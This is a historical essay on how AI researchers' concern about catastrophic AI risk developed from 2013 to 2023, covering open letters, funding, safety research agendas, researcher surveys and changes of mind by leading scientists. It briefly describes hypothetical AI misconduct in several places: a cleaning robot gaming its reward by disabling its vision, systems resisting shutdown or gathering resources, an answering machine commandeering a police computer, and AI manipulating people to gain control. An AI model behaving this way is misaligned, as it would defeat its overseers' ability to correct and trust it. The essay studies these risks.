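Stuart Russell publicly discussed the danger in 2013, on a panel at a leading AI conference. In April 2014, he published an article with three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be a mistake, and "potentially our worst mistake ever" (Pueyo, 2018, *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*).

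Hawking's name attracted press attention, and Russell's made it harder to reply that the worriers did not understand the field, since many AI scientists had taught or learned from his textbook. He had less influence on deep-learning researchers, some of whom saw him as part of an older school that their networks had overtaken. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the best-known figures in deep learning, all played down the danger in those years.

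Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in July 2014. At the time of the 2009 panel, he was planning a book on existential risks in general, with chapters on bioengineering and nanotechnology, but the chapter on AI kept growing until he moved it into its own file. Khatchadourian thought the book mainly brought the rigour of analytic philosophy to ideas that had emerged at the margins of academic thought, rather than adding new ones.

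The case for caution also became more thorough. Karnofsky had asked in 2012 why a general AI could not simply answer questions. Bostrom considered a machine that could only answer yes or no, and was not sure it would be safer. He told Khatchadourian that if somebody asked whether a DeLorean could be turned into a time machine, the machine might test its ideas to get the answer right, and so use a police computer to impound a suitable car. The example shows how answering a hard question could lead a machine to take action. It assumes that the machine can reach the police computer, which its owners could try to prevent.

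Sceptics could laugh at Bostrom's style, for example when he wondered what to conclude if a future AI had an IQ of 6,455. He also wrote that many points in the book were probably wrong, and said in an endnote that he didn't know which ones. The book became a *New York Times* best-seller. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, promoted it on Twitter, saying that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and Bill Gates recommended it too. In October 2014 Musk said that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. Most prominent AI scientists disagreed, so by the end of the year the public was hearing the warning mainly from people outside the field.

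### The meeting in Puerto Rico

Tegmark, an MIT physicist, led the Future of Life Institute, which he and others had founded that spring to work on risks from powerful technologies. The institute held a conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. Jaan Tallinn was among the funders, and he helped to organise it along with Russell, Horvitz, Selman, Peter Norvig of Google and DeepMind's three founders. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers admitted no reporters, and participants could not share one another's statements without permission.

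Unlike the 2009 panel, the conference included people from Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's institutes. Selman showed his slides in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", where Bostrom, Tallinn and Musk also spoke. Yudkowsky and Vinge joined Shane Legg of DeepMind on the session's discussion panel. Poggio attended the conference, less than three months after his interview. The rest of the programme covered jobs, law and how people might build human-level AI, and attendees had more than two hours free each afternoon to talk on the beach. Tegmark told Khatchadourian that someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights, but that by Bostrom's session people were ready to listen to each other.

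The meeting let AI scientists see which of their colleagues were willing to discuss the subject. If they had been waiting for others to go first, as people do in Granovetter's model, that mattered even though the meeting produced no new evidence about AI.

### What the signers agreed to

Tegmark circulated an open letter among the participants. By 11 January more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. More than 8,000 people signed within the year, including Hinton, Bengio, LeCun, Etzioni and both chairs of the 2009 panel.

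*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 letter from the Future of Life Institute, stated that AI research was progressing steadily and that its benefits could be huge, perhaps including the end of disease and poverty. It recommended more research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It referred to danger only as "potential pitfalls". The words "extinction", "existential risk" and "superintelligence" do not appear in the letter.

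Tegmark wanted a text acceptable both to people who feared superintelligence and to people, such as Etzioni, who thought one-sided press coverage was damaging AI's reputation. Etzioni could therefore sign it and still dismiss the fear. Khatchadourian found that most researchers who took an interest were working on nearer-term problems, such as privacy, unemployment, weapons and driverless cars. A signature showed that a scientist thought the consequences of AI deserved research, but not that the scientist feared for human survival.

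At the Royal Society in 2015, Hinton told Bostrom that he expected general AI "no sooner than 2070", and that he was pessimistic because political systems would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was then doing the research, and Hinton said that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". When Khatchadourian asked if people could control an AI, Hinton answered that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He already accepted much of the argument about control, and the matter was less pressing mainly because he expected general AI to be decades away.

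The letter came with a longer document, in which researchers who worried about superintelligence could recognise their own problems. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, began with jobs, self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. They then divided the technical work into four parts:

- verification, which asks whether the builders built the system right;
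- validity, which asks whether they built the right system;
- security against people who want to manipulate it;
- control, which asks whether people can still fix a system that they built wrong.

A proof that a system is safe has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". The proof can be valid and the system still unsafe, because φ may be false in the real world or ψ may be a poor description of what people want. Russell and his co-authors give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, when its designers really want a clean floor. If the robot can empty its container, it will repeatedly dump and clean up the same dirt.

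After discussing nearer problems, the three authors turned to general AI. They considered systems that resist being switched off, acquire resources, or improve themselves quickly, and cited work by Omohundro, Bostrom and Yudkowsky's institute. They argued that few researchers would say with great confidence that the chance of building general AI in the foreseeable future was negligible. They wrote that the probability did not have to be high to justify a modest investment, just as people insure a house that will probably never burn down. The comparison works for the probability, but a homeowner knows what the insurer will pay, and nobody knew in 2015 how much protection the research would provide. The three also objected strongly to critics who had called their concerns "anti-AI".

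### Musk's ten million dollars

On 15 January, days after the letter became public, Musk pledged 10 million dollars to the Future of Life Institute for research. He interpreted the letter generously when he gave his reason, quoted in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel 2015): "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important."

Nearly 300 teams applied, and in July the institute chose 37 of them to share about $7 million (Kumar 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Benja Fallenstein of Yudkowsky's institute received money to work on superintelligent systems, and three other teams would develop ways for AI to learn people's preferences by watching them. Other grants funded studies of economic policy, human control of weapons, and systems that explain their decisions. Tom Dietterich, then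 president of the field's American association, would study how a system can behave cautiously when it encounters something its designers didn't anticipate.

Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because Musk's programme would otherwise have had to turn down strong proposals. It considered the programme's grants the first openly meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety. Spread over at most three years, the combined funding came to more than $2.3 million a year, more than the two main institutes together spent in 2014. But many of the projects had little to do with controlling general AI.

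Only a small share of the programme's projects were on deep learning, the technique that had done most to make the subject urgent. The organisers had told finalists that requests below 100,000 dollars stood a better chance, and some applicants considered withdrawing because such a small grant hardly justified the work of applying. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was one reason so few projects were on deep learning. It also thought that some successful applicants would probably have found money elsewhere. Even so, university researchers could now list an AI safety grant on their CVs, which had hardly been possible before.

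### From superintelligence to a cleaning robot

Some machine-learning researchers became interested in safety because of faults in systems already in use. Dario Amodei, who later became head of the AI company Anthropic, worked on speech recognition at Baidu before moving to Google. In an interview (Conn 2016, *Transcript*), he described a recogniser that did very well on unaccented American speech and terribly on accented speech or noisy recordings. A Google photo program had labelled black people as gorillas. Amodei had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, but for the time being he wanted to study systems that people could build. He saw room for work between their writing about the far future and the scattered technical papers on particular faults.

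*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out five problems that were "ready for experimentation today" and illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. Its authors were researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley.

| Problem | How the robot could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to the mess |
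| Reward hacking | Its reward is for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision |
| Scalable oversight | It cannot ask about every object, so it throws away a phone along with the sweet wrappers |
| Safe exploration | While trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | It uses methods from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

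The first two of these mistakes come from a badly chosen objective, the score that the system learns to maximise. In the oversight case, the designers know the right objective but cannot practically check the system's behaviour against it often enough. In the last two cases the objective is sound, but the robot does harm because it has not learned enough about the world.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses how to stop a robot from causing side effects, such as breaking a vase. A designer could penalize the robot for breaking the vase, but an office contains too many breakable things to list, a difficulty Weld and Etzioni had met in 1994. The robot could instead lose points for any change to its surroundings, measured as the distance between their present state and their starting state. It would then try to stop everybody else from changing anything. A better version compares the result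 with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing can also cause harm, for instance when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

Another idea was to limit the robot's influence, using a measure called empowerment. This is roughly how precisely the robot can choose what happens next, measured in bits. But a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes counts as only one bit, because the robot can either press it or not. A robot that loses points for empowerment might also smash a vase now to remove its option of smashing it later. Each of these proposals fails in a way that a researcher could reproduce in a simple simulation and then try to repair.

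Amodei and his co-authors wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" of superintelligence to discuss accidents usefully, and that invoking them could lead to imprecise speculation. *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, an announcement for Google (Olah, 2016), called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". Yet two of Amodei's co-authors, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had been in Puerto Rico, and Amodei had helped Open Philanthropy review the grant applications. They knew the older literature well and chose to present its problems in a form their colleagues would accept.

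That choice made the subject much easier to join. A student could write a paper on reward hacking, compare results with a rival group and never mention extinction, so the number of people working on such problems no longer showed how many feared a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) reported that some of the problems were already becoming part of Gym, its collection of test environments for learning programs. The robot that hides from a mess does not know that anyone intends to correct it. The paper mentioned the problem of a machine that prevents its own shutdown in a parenthesis, as interesting in its own right. It predicted that the problems on its list would matter more as AI became more capable, but experiments in 2016 could not show that solutions for simple systems would still work on one able to outwit its makers.

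### Comparing the explanations by date

Technical progress, respected insiders, and money with publicity each have a claim to have started the change.

| Year | Technical results | Respected insiders | Money and publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | | |
| 2013 | Atari games | Russell speaks at an AI conference | |
| 2014 | Image captions (November) | Russell's article with Hawking (April) | *Superintelligence* (July), Musk's warning (October) |
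| 2015 | | Open letter (January) | Musk's gift (January), grants (July) |
| 2016 | AlphaGo (March) | *Concrete Problems* (June) | |

The technical results can only be part of the explanation. They came first, and Selman named them as the reason, but sudden success gives researchers as much reason to celebrate as to ask what could go wrong. The people closest to the results were among the least worried. Hinton, whose group produced AlexNet, still put general AI more than fifty years away.

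Insiders had also raised the subject before, on the 2009 panel, without changing many minds. Six years later Horvitz and Selman helped organise a meeting on much the same question, and it ended with thousands of scientists asking for research. The most obvious difference between the two occasions was better laboratory results, but the second meeting also included the outsiders and followed months of headlines.

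Some critics thought that celebrities and donors, rather than evidence, had changed attitudes. Pueyo reports an interpretation of Musk's gift as a "pre-emptive strike against negative public opinion" that might have hindered profitable AI, but offers no evidence about Musk's motives. He argues more broadly that donors and researchers were treating superintelligence as a technical matter for a small group, and that the economic system that builds it was a large part of the danger.

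The order of events counts against the simplest version of this criticism. Musk gave his money after the scientists had signed, and Thiel and Tallinn had supported the same cause for years with little effect on the field. But the donors were not only responding to the scientists. Tallinn had helped pay for the meeting where the letter circulated, and Musk, who spoke there, had been warning about AI for months and hardly needed the letter to persuade him.

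Publicity probably had the most influence on the letter itself. Francesca Rossi, who signed it, thought it very important for everybody to know that AI researchers were taking these concerns seriously. Scientists who wanted to calm the public had a reason to sign even if they had not changed their minds. The critics were also right that the evidence about control had barely changed, since no system by 2015 had tried to prevent its makers from correcting it.

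The dates best fit the view that technical progress made the other causes effective. AI scientists could ignore warnings and donations in 2009, but this became harder once some of their own forecasts had failed. Deep learning also gave them systems with faults to study, which is how Amodei said he came to the subject. Insiders and donors then influenced which problems researchers chose and who got paid to work on them.

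Even in 2016, many AI scientists did not want to discuss general AI. Conn watched all four of that summer's White House symposia on AI and repeatedly heard speakers insist on discussing only short-term issues. When the same speakers described their own research, they often brought up control, transparency and bias.

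## What surveys of AI researchers show

While speakers at the White House symposia avoided general AI in public, 352 machine-learning researchers answered confidential questions about it, including one about human extinction. Surveys like this can show what AI scientists thought as distinct from what they were willing to say publicly. But for the forty years after Michie's 1972 poll, there is almost no record of how likely AI scientists thought a catastrophe was, so we can't compare later answers with the field's views in 2005.

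### Bostrom's poll and Etzioni's

Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller ran a survey in 2012 and 2013 to get figures for *Superintelligence*. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports answers from 170 of the 549 people they approached. They defined "high-level machine intelligence", which is close to AGI, as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They told people to assume that it would exist one day and asked, "How positive or negative would be overall impact on humanity, in the long run?" Each person divided 100 per cent among five outcomes, the worst of which was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

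| Group | Answers | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% |
| Two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 6% |
| Most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 8% |

The mean across all respondents was 18 per cent, but two-thirds of the answers came from the conferences, which Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. People who travel to a conference on AGI usually think it possible and important. The Greek members and the most-cited authors, who mostly did technical work, gave much lower figures. Even so, the most-cited authors' mean of 8 per cent is surprising, because hardly any of them discussed the danger in public in 2013.

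Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire" and called any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided. If others declined for the same reason, the survey's averages are too high. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. Those three did not expect general AI later than the others did, but three people are too few to show whether skeptics were less likely to respond.

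Etzioni published a rival poll in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2016, under a headline saying experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He had asked the 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they thought people would achieve superintelligence, as Bostrom defined it, and 80 replied. None chose the next ten years, 7.5 per cent chose ten to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent chose never. Etzioni treated anything over 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and so counted 92.5 per cent of respondents as agreeing with him.

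Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine that November. They objected that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" but was still worried.

The two polls differ little on dates. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's poll typically gave a 50% chance that a machine able to do most jobs would exist by 2050, and a 50% chance that one far better than people would follow within thirty years. Most of them could also have chosen "more than 25 years" in the other poll.

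### The AI Impacts surveys

The best evidence of change comes from a questionnaire that Katja Grace of AI Impacts sent to AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. She had not published the 2024 results by October 2025, when she wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey's methods.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey sent to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, of whom 352 answered. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had, requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The question about its long-run effect was almost the same, but the worst outcome was now labelled "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median probability given for that outcome was 5 per cent. Forty-eight per cent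 of respondents wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing the risks of AI, and 12 per cent wanted less.

The 2022 survey went to about 4,270 researchers from the same two conferences, and 738 replied. The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), went to authors from five conferences and a journal, who were offered $50 each. Of the 18,459 with working addresses, 2,778 replied, or 15 per cent.

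These later surveys also asked about extinction directly. One version of the question asked how likely it was that advances in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another asked how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. In 2023 a third version added a limit of 100 years. Each respondent saw one version, chosen at random.

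| Outcome | 2022 median and mean | 2023 median and mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effect | 5%, 14% | 5%, 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 5%, 15.7% | 5%, 16.2% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 10%, 20.5% | 10%, 19.4% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | not asked | 5%, 14.4% |

OpenAI released ChatGPT between these two surveys, and public letters about the dangers of AI drew wide attention. Researchers brought forward the year in which they saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence from 2060 to 2047, but the share who gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48 to 38 per cent. These changes are consistent because respondents estimated the chance of a bad outcome on the assumption that such machines would arrive, so expecting them sooner did not have to raise that estimate.

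### Medians and means

According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, newspaper headlines in January 2024 reported that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. That figure was the median, or middle answer, which doesn't show how widely the researchers disagreed. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the 1,321 answers to the general question about extinction and found that the middle 90 per cent ranged from 0 to 70 per cent.

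An example with invented numbers explains how the mean can be so much higher than the median. Suppose that 90 researchers put the risk at 2 per cent and ten put it at 50 per cent. The median is 2 per cent, and the mean is

(90 × 2 + 10 × 50) ÷ 100 = 6.8 per cent.

If ten more people who think the risk is 50 per cent answer, the mean rises to 10.7 per cent and the median stays at 2. If the original 90 halve their estimates instead, the median halves, but the mean only falls from 6.8 to 5.9. In a group like this, the median describes the typical member, while the mean depends mostly on the number of alarmed people and how high their estimates are.

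The 2023 answers have a similar distribution, with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The median better represents what a typical AI researcher believes, but the mean is more relevant to deciding how much to spend on precautions, since the alarmed minority might be right. The median stayed at 5 per cent between 2022 and 2023 even though the share of respondents giving 10 per cent or more fell considerably, so a steady median is weak evidence that opinion hasn't changed.

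### The effect of wording

The median answer to the question about losing control was 10 per cent, twice the median for the broader question about AI advances. These estimates are inconsistent. If people lost control of an AI system and it destroyed them, advances in AI would also have caused their destruction, so the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. Different people answered the two versions, so no respondent contradicted themselves. Mentioning a specific cause probably made a catastrophe easier to imagine.

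Questions about dates had the same problem on a larger scale. In 2023, one group of respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, while another gave the same chance for every occupation by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

Grace and colleagues cite a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues that found an even stronger effect among college graduates. When the researchers showed them the odds of other rare events, such as dying from a lightning strike, before asking about existential risk, their estimates of that risk fell by a factor of nearly a million. Grace doubts that AI researchers who write 5 per cent mean a probability that small, since they could have written 0 or 1. That is a fair reply, but it does not explain what the 5 per cent is based on.

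In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) reject the practice of asking AI researchers for a probability of extinction. They argue that it treats researchers as having special knowledge of the future and leaves them no room to describe the risk in other terms. The first objection applies to using the 5 per cent figure as a measurement of the danger, but less to using the survey as a record of opinion. Before researchers were asked, people could claim that nobody in the field took extinction seriously, and the answers show that this was false.

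### Who replies

About 85 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not respond, and Scientific American suggested that the survey might over-represent those worried about AI. But the invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so most recipients could not have known that the survey would ask about extinction. About 95 per cent of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few quit because of the questions about extinction.

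Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have joined the survey out of fear of AI, yet their median was also 5 per cent. But this result also weakens the figure, because some people who can't remember thinking about a danger may choose 5 per cent simply to mean that it is unlikely and they can't rule it out.

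The people who replied were also slightly less established. In 2016 respondents averaged 2,741 citations and 8.6 years in the field, against 4,528 citations and 11.1 years for a sample of those who did not reply. Neither citations nor seniority predicted when someone expected human-level AI, but the survey team did not report whether either predicted estimates of danger.

Distortions are much larger when the respondents have chosen to attend an event on the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey in which an audience at Harvard answered nearly the same extinction question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5 per cent, more than three times that of the researchers in 2023. Small changes in wording and the later date may explain some of the difference, but a striking figure for "experts" is hard to interpret without knowing how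 they came to take part.

### Surveys since 2023

In the summer of 2024 O'Donovan and colleagues invited almost 100,000 people who had published AI papers to take a survey, and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for a probability. Only 3 per cent of those who answered named existential risk, and another 4 per cent named alignment or control. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11 per cent, followed by misuse and misinformation. Of the researchers surveyed, 87 per cent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

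O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3 per cent as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets. It is good evidence that AI researchers are not preoccupied with extinction, but it does not contradict the AI Impacts results. A researcher who thinks misinformation is certain and extinction has a 5 per cent chance may well name misinformation as the main worry. The survey had no question on whether the less likely risk deserves research. Grace also criticises the survey's methods, noting that only about 4 per cent of those invited were included in the results.

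A smaller survey, Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), asked about the reasons for researchers' views. Field wrote to about 1,090 people, most of them authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 answered. Seventy-eight per cent agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". But 43 per cent thought that people generally overstated those risks, 42 per cent agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and 35 per cent thought people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly. The objections of Feigenbaum and Doshi-Velez were therefore still common, though some people who held them must also have agreed that researchers should be concerned.

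Safety researchers made up only about 9 per cent of Field's respondents, and academics agreed with the statement about concern nearly as strongly, so safety researchers alone do not account for the 78 per cent. But many of the people invited did not reply, and those interested in safety may have been more likely to do so.

Field also asked respondents whether they knew certain terms from safety research. Of all respondents, 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for the pattern Omohundro described in 2008, or knew only the name. People who knew the term were somewhat less likely to think the risks overstated. Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but worry could also lead people to learn the terms. When he gave people a short passage to read, by Russell, Joy or someone else, their opinions barely changed. If unfamiliarity with the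 arguments were the main cause of scepticism, even a few minutes' reading might have had a bigger effect.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over three rounds. The experts could read each other's reasons and revise their ratings. On average, they saw a 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by late 2030 if governments and companies took no new precautions. That number is not comparable with the 5 per cent for extinction, because Saeri and colleagues counted either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than 100 billion dollars as catastrophic.

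### How the forecasts have fared

Each survey also included forecasts for dates that have now passed. Müller and Bostrom's respondents typically gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would be able to do most jobs by 2022, and the 2016 respondents gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2025. Neither happened, but that counts very little against the forecasters, since something with a one-in-ten chance usually doesn't happen.

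AI researchers' forecasts for particular tasks have been too early in some cases and too late in others. In 2016 they expected a robot to be able to fold laundry as well as a shop worker in under six years, but in 2023 they still expected this to happen in the future. They also expected a machine to be able to write a good high-school history essay by about 2026, but students were already handing in such essays by 2023.

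Experts can also disagree so widely that no single forecast represents their views. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of respondents to a 2025 survey gave an 81 per cent chance of AI solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematical questions, by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30 per cent.

Forecasts over a single year have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for tests of AI research ability was mostly accurate. Its respondents were not a sample of the field, and three-quarters of them gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 per cent chance. Predicting next year's test scores does not show that anyone can estimate the probability of extinction, and nobody can check those estimates until it is too late to use them.

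### Did researchers become more afraid?

The 2016 and 2023 surveys both covered Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". They also used the same questions about danger and research priorities, so the answers show which opinions changed.

| | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% |
| Want society to give safety research more priority | 48% | 70% |
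| Call Russell's problem important, or among the field's most important | 39% | 54% |
| Think it harder than other problems in AI | 33% | 57% |

Researchers' estimate of the danger did not change between the two surveys, but support for doing something about it rose considerably. The first survey covered two conferences and the second drew on six publications, but in 2023 authors from the original two conferences answered much like everyone else. The most-cited authors surveyed in 2013 gave an average of 8 per cent to existential catastrophe, and the respondents in 2023 gave an average of 9 per cent to an extremely bad outcome. The groups and definitions differ, so the match is partly luck, but the figures show no sign of a large rise in private fear over those ten years.

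AI scientists seem to have come to regard controlling advanced systems as a real and difficult research problem. By 2016, papers such as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* showed what work on it might look like, and by 2023 many AI scientists had used a chatbot that misunderstood instructions or invented facts. A scientist could come to support such research without changing their estimate of the risk of extinction.

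In 2016, 63 per cent of the AI researchers surveyed thought working on the problem was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, and only about 8 per cent thought it more valuable. In 2023 most still did not think working on it was more valuable, although a majority now considered the problem very important. More than half also attributed other people's concerns about future AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of the research.

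A third of the 2016 respondents had thought little or very little about when human-level AI might arrive. Many probably formed their estimate of the danger when they filled in the questionnaire, which fits Krueger's memory of colleagues who had never considered the question. It would therefore be a mistake to read the steady 5 per cent as a fear that researchers had kept secret for years. But the figures do undermine the explanation that AI scientists had neglected the danger because they thought it was zero. A typical AI scientist in 2016 would not have said that, and still saw no reason to work on it.

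### The standard textbook

Covering a subject in a textbook takes more commitment than answering a questionnaire, because textbook authors have to find room for the subject and expect students to learn it. Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* has had four editions since 1995, and each new edition gave more attention to the danger from general AI than the one before.

The first edition of the standard AI textbook closed with about a page headed "What If We Do Succeed?" The second edition, which students were using in 2005, had about four pages on the ethics and risks of developing AI. It listed several problems, including lost jobs and lost privacy, and the last was that success in AI might mean the end of the human race. AI scientists of that time could therefore find the idea in their standard textbook, more than 950 pages in.

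In the third edition, from 2009, the section grew to about six pages and discussed Friendly AI and Omohundro's chess robot. Most of those pages still dealt with other questions, such as who is responsible when a medical program makes a mistake.

The 2020 edition changed what the book said AI researchers should build. Earlier editions taught students to design programs that maximise an objective supplied by the designer. Russell and Norvig explained in the first chapter of the new edition that this approach is unsafe for very capable systems, because people can't write down everything they want. Later chapters gave the mathematics of machines that remain uncertain about human preferences and therefore have a reason to let people switch them off.

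Russell had been warning about this problem in public since 2013, so the 2020 edition of his textbook is better evidence of his own change of emphasis than of the field's. It also reached people who would never have answered a survey about extinction. Earlier editions covered the risks in the philosophy chapter, which lecturers could leave out, but the 2020 edition raises them in the introduction.

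## Where the concern stands since 2023

Before the new edition of his textbook came out, Russell made the same argument in *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book for general readers. Yoshua Bengio read a draft, understood the reasoning, decided that the danger might matter in some distant future, and went on with his research. In the spring of 2023, he and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the three best-known figures in deep learning, said publicly that they had changed their minds.

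### Hinton's and Bengio's reasons

Hinton announced in early May 2023 that he was leaving Google, partly because he was 75 and partly because he now saw digital intelligence differently. He told PBS that for about fifty years he had expected computers to get better as people made them more like the brain. Then he suddenly realised that they might already be learning better than the brain does.

Hinton's explanation, which Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, starts with the fact that people can run many copies of one model on different machines and share whatever one copy learns with all the others. Someone who understands quantum mechanics can pass it on only through long and painful teaching. Hinton added that models have far fewer connections than a brain but hold perhaps a thousand times as much knowledge as a person. He then argued, much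 as Omohundro had in 2008, that somebody will sooner or later let such systems set their own subgoals, and that gaining more control is a useful subgoal for almost any purpose. A system that had learned from every novel and all of Machiavelli could also achieve its goals by manipulating people, even if it didn't directly control any machinery.

Hinton had changed his mind only about the timing. In 2015 he already doubted that people could control a machine more intelligent than themselves, but he thought such a machine was decades away. The thousandfold figure is weak evidence about timing because it concerns stored facts, and a system that knows a great deal may still plan badly.

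In August 2023 Bengio explained his change of mind more fully in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. When ChatGPT appeared, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it handled language, which he had not expected to see for a long time. GPT-4 then brought clear progress in deliberate reasoning, the ability he had spent years trying to add to neural networks, and the progress seemed to have come mostly from more computing power and training. He had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, but now put it at 5 to 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. He had good reasons to shorten his estimate, though the new range is narrow given that his previous estimate had just proved wrong.

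Bengio also explained why he had set the danger aside for so long. His laboratory's systems were too incompetent to feel threatening, and if human-level AI was so far off, it would probably work quite differently, so nobody could design safeguards for it yet. AI scientists had reasoned the same way in 2005. Few of them had given his other reason, that accepting the danger meant asking whether his life's work had been good. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said he had known some of the arguments from books and conversations but took them seriously only when he began to think about the future of his children and grandchild.

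Bengio had therefore encountered the case for caution years earlier, in Russell's draft and in the long email exchange with Krueger in 2014, but it was a chatbot that led him to change what he did. He then read more about safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. Yann LeCun, the third of the group, saw the same systems and was not persuaded, and he and Bengio still debate the subject as friends.

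### One sentence about extinction

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. By early May more than 27,000 people, including Bengio, had signed it. Because the letter proposed a specific remedy, people who shared the worry could still object to the pause.

Krueger, by then at Cambridge, suggested a single sentence that more people could accept. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published it on 30 May. Its signers agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", as it is for pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers on that scale. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Norvig among the signers, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader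 of Meta, LeCun's employer, had signed. The press release also cited a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future.

Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the sceptical panel of 2009, also signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. So did many signatories of the 2015 open letter, which had avoided the word "extinction".

The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. The organisers wanted to make that easier and "to create common knowledge" of how many experts shared the concern. In Granovetter's terms, they were trying to reach people with high thresholds by showing them all at once that hundreds of others had spoken, including the two most-cited computer scientists in the world.

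Signing meant less than the headlines suggested, because the sentence gives no probability, date or policy. Someone who put the risk at one per cent could sign it in good conscience. The few hundred signers were also a small part of a field with many thousands of published authors, whose typical estimate of the danger had not changed since 2016. The main change in 2023 was in who would say "extinction" in public and how little they risked by saying it.

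### Governments take it up

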